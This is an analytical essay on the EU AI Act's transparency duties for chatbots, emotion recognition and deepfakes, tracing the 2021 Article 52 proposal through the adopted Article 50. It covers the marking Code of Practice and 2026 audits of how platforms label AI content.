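# Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes in the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal

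## Deciding who had to disclose what under Article 52

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU adopted it in amended form in 2024. Article 52 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) dealt with transparency. It was meant to let people know when they were dealing with an AI system, when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by bodily or behavioural traits, and when realistic images, audio or video were artificial (deepfakes). The Commission wanted to counter impersonation and deception, and to let people make informed choices or step back from a situation.

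Article 52 had four short paragraphs. The first three each attached a disclosure duty to a kind of AI system. The fourth kept the heavier requirements for high-risk systems, which cover data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, in force alongside them. Who had to disclose depended largely on two defined roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, which the 2021 text called a "user", runs a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

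| Paragraph | System | Who owed the duty | Who had to know | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI intended to interact with people | Provider, through the design | The people interacting with it | Cases where the AI is obvious; systems authorised by law to fight crime, unless the public uses them to report crimes |
| 2 | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems | Deployer | The people exposed to the system | Biometric categorisation that the law permits for fighting crime; none for emotion recognition |
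| 3 | AI that makes deepfakes | Deployer | Not specified | Uses authorised by law to fight crime; uses necessary for free expression, the arts and sciences, with safeguards for third parties |

Suppose a bank answers its customer line with a phone bot, uses software to score callers' emotions from their voices, broadcasts an advert in which a synthetic celebrity recommends its mortgages, and sends out a newsletter written by a language model. One of its customers, at home and for fun, makes a fake clip of the bank's chief executive. Article 52 covered three of these five activities, one of them only under a certain condition.

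### The phone bot

Under paragraph 1, the bot's provider had to build it so that callers would learn they were talking to a machine. If the bank bought a finished product from a software firm, only the firm had this duty. If the bank had the bot built and ran it under its own brand, the bank was the provider. A bank that bought a compliant bot and then switched off the opening announcement would not have breached paragraph 1, at least on its plain wording.

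No announcement was necessary where the use of AI was "obvious from the circumstances and the context of use". The Commission did not specify to whom it had to be obvious, though the adopted Act later did. Nearly everyone can tell that a tinny voice reading out menu options is a machine, but a software engineer may recognise a fluent synthetic voice when a pensioner does not.

The crime exception would have covered, for instance, a chatbot that the law allows to pose as a buyer of stolen cards, and its wording did not limit it to police forces. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, called the exception too broad in *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). Citing the presumption of innocence, they wanted stronger safeguards for systems that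 detect or prevent crime than for those that help to investigate or prosecute it. They partly accepted that an undercover bot is useless if it announces itself. Where secrecy rules out telling the public, they asked operators to register the system with the supervisory authority instead. The proposal included a register, but only for high-risk systems.

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted an advantage of placing the duty on providers. California's 2018 bot law binds the person who uses a bot to mislead people into a purchase or a vote, so enforcing it can require identifying the person behind an account. Under paragraph 1, a regulator only had to find the company that supplied the bot. But they objected that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down once anyone can rent a general text generator. They asked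 whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should end every string with "#bot" because it can write Twitter posts, when it can just as easily draft legislation. They suggested dropping the distinction between the two roles.

The definition of provider partly settles who must disclose. A firm that builds a customer chatbot on GPT-3 and runs it under its own name is the provider of that chatbot, so OpenAI need not label every sentence its model writes. But Article 52(1) does not apply when a person pastes generated posts into an account by hand, because no AI system is then interacting with anybody.

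### Scoring callers' voices

For the voice software, the bank had the disclosure duty instead, because it was the deployer of an emotion recognition system. It had to inform the people exposed to the system, which meant the callers and also the call-centre staff if the software processed their side of the recordings.

It is harder to tell whether the software was an emotion recognition system at all. The European Commission defined such a system as AI that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. A biometric categorisation system used biometric data to assign people to categories such as age, sex, tattoos, ethnic origin or political orientation. Biometric data meant personal data produced by specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Recital 7, in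 the proposal's preamble, tied this definition to the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which left little room to read it loosely.

The bank's software converts the recording of a call into measurements such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pauses. If those measurements are detailed enough to distinguish the caller from everyone else, as a voiceprint is, they are biometric data and the bank must notify the caller. Otherwise, paragraph 2 requires no notice, even though the software reaches the same conclusion about the caller's anger. The reference to data "resulting from" technical processing suggests that the test applies to the derived measurements, though one could argue that the recording itself identifies the caller and that this should suffice. A tool that infers anger from the words of a transcript is even further outside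 the paragraph's scope.

The crime exception in paragraph 2 was odd because it covered biometric categorisation but not emotion recognition. A police force that lawfully sorted faces in a crowd by age did not have to tell the people in it, but a force that ran an emotion detector on a suspect's voice had to tell the suspect. The adopted Act removed this difference.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius could not work out what paragraph 2 added to existing law. The GDPR already obliges those who process personal data to tell people that they do so and why, and the EDPB already expected camera operators to state their purposes on a sign. They wondered whether the Commission had in mind systems that process no personal data, as some developers of video analytics for shops say of their products, but the definitions rule that out because biometric data are personal data. Paragraph 2 therefore applied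 only to processing that the GDPR already covered, and only to part of it.

A Hungarian case shows how large the remainder was. On 8 February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which had been doing almost exactly what the imaginary bank does. According to the authority's summary, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), software searched the new recordings of customer calls each night for keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff chose from the list whom to call back. Callers did not know about this and had no technical means of objecting. The law firm CMS, in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, adds that the bank's privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention. The authority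 fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions unless it brought the practice into line with the GDPR.

None of this depended on whether a voice measurement could uniquely identify anyone. The authority's list of infringements does not include Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers sensitive data such as biometrics. This proves little by itself, since Article 9 restricts biometric data only where the purpose is identification. Still, if Article 52 had been in force, Budapest Bank could have argued that paragraph 2 did not cover its software, an argument that would not have helped it under the GDPR.

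One sentence at the start of the call would have satisfied paragraph 2, but it would not have made the bank's processing lawful. The authority also found that the bank lacked a valid legal basis and had taken no real measures against risks that its own impact assessment rated as high. CMS reads the decision as a hint that only informed, freely given consent would be a valid basis for such processing, although the authority did not call AI analysis of customer calls unlawful in itself.

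The way the case came to light supports a separate duty. The authority learned of the software during another procedure. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) that the investigation covered the period from May 2018 to September 2021. Customers cannot complain about an analysis they don't know about, and a spoken notice reaches people who never open a privacy policy. However, paragraph 2 did not require a spoken notice, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that its wording was no stronger than the GDPR's.

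The EDPB and EDPS thought disclosure was the wrong remedy. They called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it banned, except for well-specified health and research purposes. They also asked for a ban on using biometrics to categorise people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds of discrimination. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that treating secrecy as the main fault would make inferring emotions seem respectable when it has little or no scientific basis. They quoted a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. The review covered faces, so it is evidence against voice scoring only by analogy.

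The Commission's answer to both is in recital 41. Under that recital, classing a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful, with emotion detection given as an example, and the regulation does not supply a legal ground for processing personal data. On this view, the notice to callers was a minimum requirement on top of the GDPR and did not itself permit the system's use. The Budapest decision supports this reading, though it is only one decision. But this approach leaves data protection authorities to prohibit uses case by case, and a caller who hears the notice has little choice if hanging up means going without the bank's services. The legislators later adopted a partial ban on emotion detection, covering workplaces and schools.

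Budapest Bank, as CMS notes, also used its results to rate the quality of its staff's work. The Commission treated AI for monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk, and under paragraph 4 the transparency duties applied in addition to the high-risk requirements. A bank that scored both its call handlers and its callers would therefore have had to give notice and use a system that met those requirements.

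### The celebrity, the newsletter and the home-made clip

Paragraph 3 covered images, audio and video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places or other entities or events" and that people would wrongly take for authentic. The advert qualifies because the celebrity exists, the likeness is close, and viewers may believe that she recorded the endorsement. It doesn't matter whether she consented or whether the bank meant to deceive anyone. In *Deep fakes*, a 2021 survey of how scholars and companies define the term, Fernandez found that they agreed on two elements, the use of AI and the intent of the creator. The Commission required only the use of AI, so a regulator does not have to prove what the bank intended.

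Keeping AI as the dividing line is a problem because, as Fernandez also pointed out, deepfakes are hard to separate from "cheap fakes", which people make with simpler editing. An equally misleading advert with a lookalike actor would have needed no label. It is also not entirely clear who the deployer is. If an advertising agency operated the generator, the agency seems to be the deployer, and a bank that only bought and broadcast the finished film may have had no duty to disclose.

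The bank could hardly have relied on the exception for uses "necessary" for freedom of expression or freedom of the arts and sciences. A satirical programme would have a better claim, but the exception was still subject to "appropriate safeguards" for third parties such as the celebrity. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the Commission did not specify what these safeguards were or who would apply them.

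The deepfake notice was the vaguest of the three. Paragraphs 1 and 2 identify the people who must be told about the system, but paragraph 3 has only the verb "disclose" and does not specify to whom, when or how. The bank might run a line of text across the whole advert, add a credit in the last second or put a sentence on its website, and claim compliance in each case. Recital 70 mentions labelling the output, which suggests a notice on the content itself, but recitals are not legally binding. Its sentence on accessible formats for people with disabilities comes before the passage on deepfakes and seems to concern only the other two notices.

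It was also unclear whether a picture of an ordinary scene needed a label. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked about a business that generates a bland boardroom scene instead of buying a stock photo, which would not have shown its real offices either. The answer depends on what "existing" means in paragraph 3. If it means a particular boardroom, the picture resembles none and needs no label. If it means the sort of thing that exists, the paragraph covers nearly every realistic image. The narrower reading fits better with the Commission's aim of addressing impersonation and deception. Under that reading, the duty would cover the bank's celebrity but not an invented branch manager who looks like nobody in particular.

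They also doubted that the duty was needed, because EU law already bans misleading commercial practices and consumer authorities seemed better placed to act than product regulators. This is a fair point about the bank, but a weaker one about a political party or campaign group, which sells nothing and so mostly falls outside consumer law. Their example of software that sharpens a blurred image by inferring the missing detail is harder to answer. The deployer, who had to make the disclosure, may not realise that the detail is synthetic, while the provider, who does, had no duty to disclose it under paragraph 3.

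The deepfake rule does not cover the newsletter because it is text. Neither does paragraph 1, because the newsletter does not interact with anyone. A false story about a rival bank's collapse would have needed no label if a language model wrote it, but would have needed one if the cloned voice of a well-known newsreader read it out. The adopted Act later extended the disclosure duties to some published text.

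Nobody had to label the home-made clip, however widely it spread. The customer who made it was not a deployer, because his activity was personal and non-professional, and the company behind his app owed nothing under paragraph 3, which bound only deployers. The same gap covers a man who makes a pornographic deepfake of an acquaintance for himself. Fernandez reports that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that women made up 90% of the targets. A label would have done little to help the woman, since paragraph 3 protected audiences. One can defend it by leaving victims to privacy and criminal law, but Fernandez writes that lawyers who had tried the existing patchwork of privacy and copyright rules had met with little success.

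### Fines and enforcement

The proposal did attach a sanction to the deepfake duty, although Fernandez argued in the same commentary that it had no explicit one and so gave little incentive to comply. Article 71(4) covered breaches of any obligation outside Articles 5 and 10, including Article 52. It capped fines at €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion would have faced up to €80 million. Only the prohibited practices in Article 5 and the data requirements in Article 10 carried a higher ceiling, €30 million or 6%. Fernandez's complaint is still valid in a narrower form, because Article 71(4) concerns "non-compliance of the AI system", and under Article 52(2) and (3) the system may work perfectly while its deployer fails to make the disclosure. Article 71(1), which required member states to penalise infringements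 of the regulation generally, probably covers that case.

Member states had to designate market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules, to enforce the duty. For banks, Article 63(4) gave the task to the financial supervisor, so Budapest Bank would have answered to one authority for its notices under Article 52 and to another for the same software under the GDPR. More seriously, Fernandez, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius all doubted that such authorities had the forensic skill to investigate undeclared deepfakes. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also questioned whether the authorities could identify a professional who uses an AI system without selling one. The European Commission required staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, and estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time posts for the entire regulation. The proposal gave the person whom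 the bank failed to tell no role in enforcement. The EDPB and EDPS called the absence of affected individuals from the text a "blind spot" and urged the legislators to add their rights and remedies.

Fernandez thought the only remedy for a deepfake product that proved dangerous was to add it to the list of high-risk systems in Annex III. Her example was DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Article 67 offered a shorter route, because an authority that found a compliant system to endanger safety or fundamental rights could order the operator to remove the risk or withdraw the system without changing the list. Changing the list would have been harder than she suggested, since the Commission could add systems only within areas already on it.

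She also found it hard to justify that Annex III treated AI that detects deepfakes as high-risk but not AI that makes them, although developers often improve the two by pitting them against each other. Her description is slightly too wide, because recital 38 confines the high-risk class to detectors that law enforcement authorities use, which leaves out a newspaper's detector. The listing is defensible given that the Commission classified AI by purpose rather than technique, since a faulty detector in police hands can contribute to an arrest or discredit genuine evidence. But the same method took no account of what a generator can do in private hands, where neither the app's maker nor a person using it at home had to give anyone notice.

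## How the duties were extended to generative AI

Article 50 of the adopted AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, now requires providers of generative AI systems, including makers of deepfake apps, to mark what their systems produce. A person who uses such an app at home still has no duty under the article. The legislators took three years to reach this result, and the Council had drafted most of the changes to the older duties before ChatGPT made generative AI a political issue.

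### From the Council's first draft to the adopted Act

On 29 November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, circulated a partial rewrite of the European Commission's proposal. It did not change the transparency duties in Article 52, but its recital 6 mentioned "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images, a year before ChatGPT was released. Under a new Article 52a, however, selling or using a general-purpose AI system would not have triggered any of the regulation's requirements. On a plain reading, this would have exempted the most versatile generative systems.

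The Council agreed its negotiating position, the general approach, on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, which was too soon for the text to reflect it. The text introduced the "reasonably well-informed" person as the standard for judging whether a chatbot is obviously a machine. It also exempted police emotion recognition, set a deadline for giving notice, and exempted evidently artistic deepfakes from disclosure altogether.

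Parliament negotiated its position the following spring, when ChatGPT was being widely discussed. The European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023) refer to emotion recognition from "biometric or biometrics-based data", a wider category than the Commission's. In the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, Parliament added text to the deepfake paragraph and extended the chatbot duty to providers of the models behind generative AI. It also proposed a lighter disclosure duty for artistic works, for which the Council had proposed none.

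Neither position required anyone to make generated content detectable by machine. That duty and the current rule on published text emerged from the final negotiations, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

| Matter | Article 52 (2021) | Article 50 (2024) | Origin of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | No notice where the AI is obvious | No notice where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person | Council, 2022 |
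| Police emotion recognition | Notice due | Exempt where the law permits it, with safeguards | Council, 2022 |
| Artistic deepfakes | Exempt where necessary for free expression or the arts | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works | Parliament, 2023 |
| Timing | Not specified | At the latest at first interaction or exposure | Council, 2022 |
| Synthetic audio, image, video and text | No marking | Provider must ensure machine-readable marking and detectability | Final negotiations, 2023 |
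| Text informing the public on matters of public interest | No label | Deployer must label it, unless a human reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility | Parliament's addition of text, reworked in the final negotiations |

Article 50 is stricter about artistic works than the 2021 proposal was. Under the proposal, a campaign group could have argued that it did not have to label a deepfake of a minister because the clip was necessary for its freedom of expression. Article 50 has no such general exception, so the group must label the clip. If the clip is evident satire, the group must still disclose the use of AI but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

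The police exemption for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation is also wider than it appears in the table. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it is enough for the general rules on police powers to permit the undisclosed use, while the other exceptions require a law that authorises it.

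### How marking works

Article 50(2) does not prescribe a marking technique. The practical detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which six independent experts wrote for the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, and published on 10 June 2026. The code requires most generators of images, audio and video to use two layers of marking, because either layer alone can fail.

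One layer is metadata stored in the file, stating that AI made or altered the content. The provider signs this metadata cryptographically so software can tell who issued it and whether anyone has changed it. But a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata. The other layer is a watermark, a pattern of changes to the pixels or sound samples that people cannot perceive and that should survive copying, cropping and compression.

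Text is harder to mark because a chat reply has no file to hold metadata and no pixels to alter. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each new token (a word or part of one), and the model is made more likely to choose from the favoured half. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens, which make up about 50% of ordinary writing. If they make up 60% of watermarked text, the test is nearly useless at 50 tokens, because about one human text in ten reaches that share by chance. The figure falls to roughly one in 350 at 200 tokens and to less than one in a billion at 1,000. Rewording a watermarked passage moves the share back towards 50%.

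Bontcheva and colleagues require a watermark only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). Text inside a PDF or Word file must also carry signed metadata.

A mark is useful only if people can detect it, so signatories must offer a free detector, although smaller providers may charge for heavy use. The detector reports whether the provider's own system made the content and, where feasible, which kind of mark it found. Signatories may limit the detector for text watermarks to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because it makes more mistakes. A negative result does not show that a human made the content, because another company's generator may have produced it. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to connect their tools, for instance through a shared detector or a public "signpost" in the content that names the right one. Some companies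 already cooperate, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in work that includes SynthID, Google's watermark.

Machine-readable marks are hard to reconcile with the rule that people must be notified by their first exposure to the content. The European Commission addresses this by treating first exposure as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens a detection tool. That interpretation doesn't fit easily with the ordinary meaning of "first exposure", and the marks don't inform viewers who have no reason to check. Platforms could read the marks and show everyone a notice, but under Article 50 the Commission only encourages them to do so.

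### Whether providers can meet the marking duty

Critics argue that nobody can comply with Article 50(2) as written, and its wording lends their argument support. The provision's first sentence requires providers, without qualification, to ensure that outputs carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as artificial. The qualifier "as far as this is technically feasible" appears only in the second sentence, which requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. Interoperability standards exist only for signed metadata, and forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, is not mature enough to make up for this.

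The proposed solution is to combine marking techniques and judge them together. The European Commission adds that providers need not use technology that does not yet exist, but they cannot use their own lack of resources as an excuse. It also excludes outputs that it would make little sense to mark, such as single words, captions, source code and messages that only machines read.

This is a reasonable answer for images, audio and video, but it leaves some text unmarked. The Code requires no watermark for text between a caption and 200 tokens in length, a range that includes many social media posts, and plain text cannot carry metadata. Providers may log their outputs to recognise them later, but under the Code logging is optional and not sufficient on its own. The machine-written Twitter posts that led Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius to ask about "#bot" in 2021 would therefore still carry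 no mark. A court that took the first sentence literally could find a provider in breach even if it had followed the Code, because signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

Under the Code, marks should also be robust enough to withstand screenshots, paraphrasing, repeated translation, re-recording with a camera and deliberate attacks, as far as feasible. But the Code sets no maximum error rate, and companies test their marks against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. This makes the duty possible to meet, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

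Article 50 also covers open-source systems, but a person who runs a generator on their own computer can often disable a watermark that the software adds after generation. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage but do not require model developers to build the watermark into the model itself, which makes it harder to remove. Marking will identify much of the output of companies that cooperate, but it is much weaker against a fraudster who chooses a tool to avoid marking.

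### Which content needs a visible label

Deployers cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark to meet their own duty. They must decide whether an image, recording or video is a deepfake, and the European Commission breaks the definition into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The content resembles its subject closely, though not necessarily exactly.
2. The subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed.
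3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity (such as an animal) or event.
4. The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to somebody in the foreseeable audience.

The second condition settles the old question of what "existing" means by giving the word a broad meaning. A realistic invented person can now count, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. This helps prevent deception, since a fictitious doctor can promote a fake cure as effectively as a real doctor can. But it stretches the statute, which uses the word "existing" rather than "plausible", and the Court of Justice may prefer the narrower reading.

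Whether content is a deepfake then depends largely on the fourth condition, which may be met if the content would fool children or elderly people who will foreseeably see it, even if it would not fool an average viewer. Context can also prevent deception. Cinema audiences do not expect a generated prairie behind real actors to be authentic, so the film-maker need not label it, but a fully generated actor probably makes the film a deepfake.

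The duty to label text is narrower, applying only when a deployer publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public about matters such as politics, health, consumer safety or the economy. Novels, private correspondence and ordinary product descriptions fall outside it. The exception for reviewed text requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and check the facts, and a person or organisation to take legal responsibility for publication. Neither a spell-check nor review by another AI system is enough. The exception lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

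Under this exception, an article written entirely by AI may go unlabelled if an editor has properly reviewed it. The label therefore indicates a lack of human oversight more than the use of AI. That is defensible if the concern is error and manipulation, but it will disappoint readers who want to know whether a person wrote the article.

Bontcheva and colleagues require a label with the letters "AI", or a national equivalent where language law mandates one, placed where people notice it without clicking. The Commission offers a free EU icon in three variants, and deployers may add whether AI generated or only modified the content. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start, or another sound signal that the deployer has explained to listeners.

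#### How much AI use is enough

The European Commission looks at the effect of an edit, and neither the Code nor the guidelines set a percentage of AI involvement that triggers a mark or a label. Under Article 50(2), providers do not have to mark standard editing or changes that leave the input and its meaning substantially intact. This exemption covers correcting grammar, translating a text, blurring faces and colouring a black-and-white photograph, but not summarising an article, swapping a face or removing an object in a way that changes the message.

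Judging an edit by its effect is a better principle than using a percentage, which would be easier to apply but would give odd results. Changing one word in a politician's recorded sentence can reverse its meaning, while noise reduction alters every second of a recording without changing the message. But judging by effect is hard to automate, because a provider has to build the marking into its software before it knows what a customer will edit. The same tool may remove a passer-by from a holiday photo or a witness from a news photo.

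The sharpening software that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described is hard to classify. The Commission lists sharpening "for enhanced clarity" as standard editing, but if the software generates plausible digits for a blurred number plate, it adds information that the camera did not record. By the Commission's own test, the result should carry a mark. Translation is uncertain too. It needs no mark under Article 50(2), yet the guidelines give a human-reviewed translation as an example of text that needs no label because it was reviewed, which implies that an unreviewed translation would need one.

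A cautious provider may mark everything, in which case a colour-corrected press photo and an invented one would carry the same mark unless the metadata also records what the software did. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record this but leave it optional.

### What changes for the bank

The provider of a bank's phone bot can hardly still argue that the bot's machine voice makes an announcement unnecessary. The European Commission limits the exception for obvious AI to cases with "almost no doubt left" and rules it out where vulnerable people may use the system and find it less obvious that it is AI. One announcement is usually enough, but bots that give financial advice or handle complaints will probably have to repeat it. If a customer has an AI agent call the bank, the agent must disclose that it is AI. In the Commission's view, it must also disclose on whose behalf it is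 calling, although Article 50(1) does not mention this.

The marking duty also covers the bot's synthetic speech. The guidelines exempt audio that people hear immediately, if marking is not feasible and they know it is artificial. The exemption does not cover recorded content, so a bank that records its calls may be unable to use it.

The bank is now much more likely to have to notify callers about the software that scores emotions. The adopted Act dropped the words about unique identification from its definition of biometric data, so the bank can no longer rely on them to argue that pitch and loudness fall outside the definition because they do not identify anyone. Some doubt remains, because recital 14 still refers to the GDPR's definition. The duty to notify applies even if the software analyses recordings after the call, as Budapest Bank's did overnight. The Act also treats all emotion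 recognition that it does not prohibit as high-risk. It prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, so the bank may not use the software to infer its call handlers' emotions from their voices, even if it notifies them.

The Commission has clarified that if the bank lets an advertising agency decide whether and how to use AI in the celebrity advert, the agency, not the bank, is the deployer and must add the label. A line on the bank's website would no longer be enough, because the notice must appear when viewers first see the advert. The invented branch manager who resembles no particular person now probably needs a label too.

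The bank may still send out AI-written promotional copy without a label. It must label an AI-written article in the same newsletter about interest rates or the collapse of a rival, because the article informs the public about the economy. The label is not required if a competent employee checks the article's substance and the bank accepts editorial responsibility. Whether or not the bank must label the text, the provider of the language model must mark it, subject to the limits on short passages.

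The customer may post the home-made clip of the chief executive on social media without a label, but the company behind the app he used must mark it. The mark helps a platform or journalist who checks the file, but it does not help the chief executive if nobody checks.

### Dates, fines and signatories

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A law amending the Act, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, and that period has now expired. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes the extension as if it also covered visible labels. The later guidelines confine it to marking, so deployers had to label their deepfakes from 2 August. Deepfakes made before then need no label, but AI text generated before 2 August needs one if its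 deployer publishes it after that date and no exception applies.

The maximum fine fell to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the bank with a turnover of €2 billion would face up to €60 million instead of €80 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts. The fines now clearly cover deployers who fail to disclose, as well as providers. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules, while the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, which partly addresses the EDPB and EDPS's objection that the proposal ignored the people affected.

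The Commission declared the Code adequate on 8 July 2026 and the AI Board of member states agreed the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's briefing *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed as providers. Adobe, Amazon, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list.

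Companies that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties but must show by other means that they comply. The European Commission expects them to compare their own measures with those in the Code and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Authorities may reduce a fine for a company that has kept its commitments under the Code.

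## Checking whether disclosures are made and what they do

Most evidence on whether disclosures reach people comes from social media, because outsiders can see for themselves whether a post carries a label.

### How many deepfakes carry a label

For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026, four weeks after Article 50 began to apply. They searched for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and five about AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then checked a random 500 posts by hand against the European Commission's four conditions for a deepfake, judging them as someone with little digital experience would.

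They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them through the risk words. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels, which the uploader or the platform may have added. The deepfakes with visible view counts had a median of 160,000 views. Labels were more common on posts found through the AI words, perhaps because people who tag their work as AI are also more willing to declare it.

The 33% is a rough figure. With only 43 deepfakes, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The annotators also counted only content with clear signs of AI generation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes, and it is unclear whether platforms label those more or less often. Five posts carried an AI label even though the annotators saw no clear sign of AI in them.

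The figure also does not measure how many people broke the law, which Rijsbosch and colleagues did not try to assess. More than two-fifths of the 10,722 posts dated from before July 2026, and deepfakes made before 2 August need no label. Private individuals are exempt whatever the date. Providers of generators already on the market also had until 2 December to start marking their output, so repeating the audit in 2027 would be a much better test of Article 50.

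Labelling seems to have improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which found labels on about half of the AI content on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram, even counting hashtags. Creators had added most of those labels. In the 2026 sample, 58% of all AI-made content had a platform label or some other visible notice, and creators had added only about 40% of the labels on TikTok and Instagram. The two audits used different sampling methods, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

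Some labels are also easy to miss. About 40% of labels on Instagram and 18% on YouTube appear only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. The Code of Practice bars deployers who sign it from placing labels this way, but it does not govern how platforms display their own labels.

### Where the marks get lost

On 21 September Rijsbosch and colleagues tested the platforms directly. They asked ten popular AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. They got 17 files, because not every tool made both. They posted the files from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours.

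Fifteen of the 17 files, from nine of the ten toolmakers, carried a machine-readable mark. *Missing the Mark*, an earlier audit by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, found adequate marking in only a minority of 50 widely used image generators. The newer result is better, but ten well-known tools are a more favourable sample than fifty. Only four of the 17 files had an invisible watermark that the public detection tools could find. The other eleven marked files seem to have had only metadata marks.

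The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The audit's summary describes all of these uploads as carrying standard provenance signals, which is slightly wrong, because the two files from Luma, a video and image generator, had only a visible watermark. Excluding uploads of those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52, or 65%.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled, September 2026 | Uploads labelled in the earlier Indicator test | Labels visible without a click |
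|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 14% | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | About a third | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | Not tested | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | About half | 82% |

Mantzarlis published the earlier test in Indicator in 2026 as *AI Labeling Is Still Very Much a Work in Progress*. He used only content from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models. In the September test, Instagram labelled five of five uploads from those companies' models, TikTok three of five and YouTube one of two. Instagram has apparently improved a great deal, but the samples are too small to conclude much about TikTok or YouTube.

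Many of the misses are hard to excuse on technical grounds, because the platforms evidently can read marks but do not do so consistently. All four platforms labelled everything from Gemini. But TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files and X missed both of Adobe's, even though these files contained signed metadata that a free online tool could read.

Platforms also remove marks. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, except for those that Google's and OpenAI's detectors use. This is good evidence for requiring a watermark as well as metadata, as the Code does. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the file. Someone who saves a video from Instagram and reposts it on X will therefore often pass on a file without metadata, even if the toolmaker marked it carefully.

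Article 50 does little about this, because a platform that only hosts a post is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system that made it. The platform's duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public security or fundamental rights. Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one measure they can take, but does not require it. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend clear labels that stay on content when people reshare it.

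The DSA covers more than the AI Act in two respects. Article 35(1)(k) covers deceptive images however people made them, so it includes the "cheap fakes" that Article 50 leaves out. It also applies to posts by private individuals, so Instagram may have reason to label the bank customer's home-made clip. Whether Instagram labels the clip depends largely on its own rules and software.

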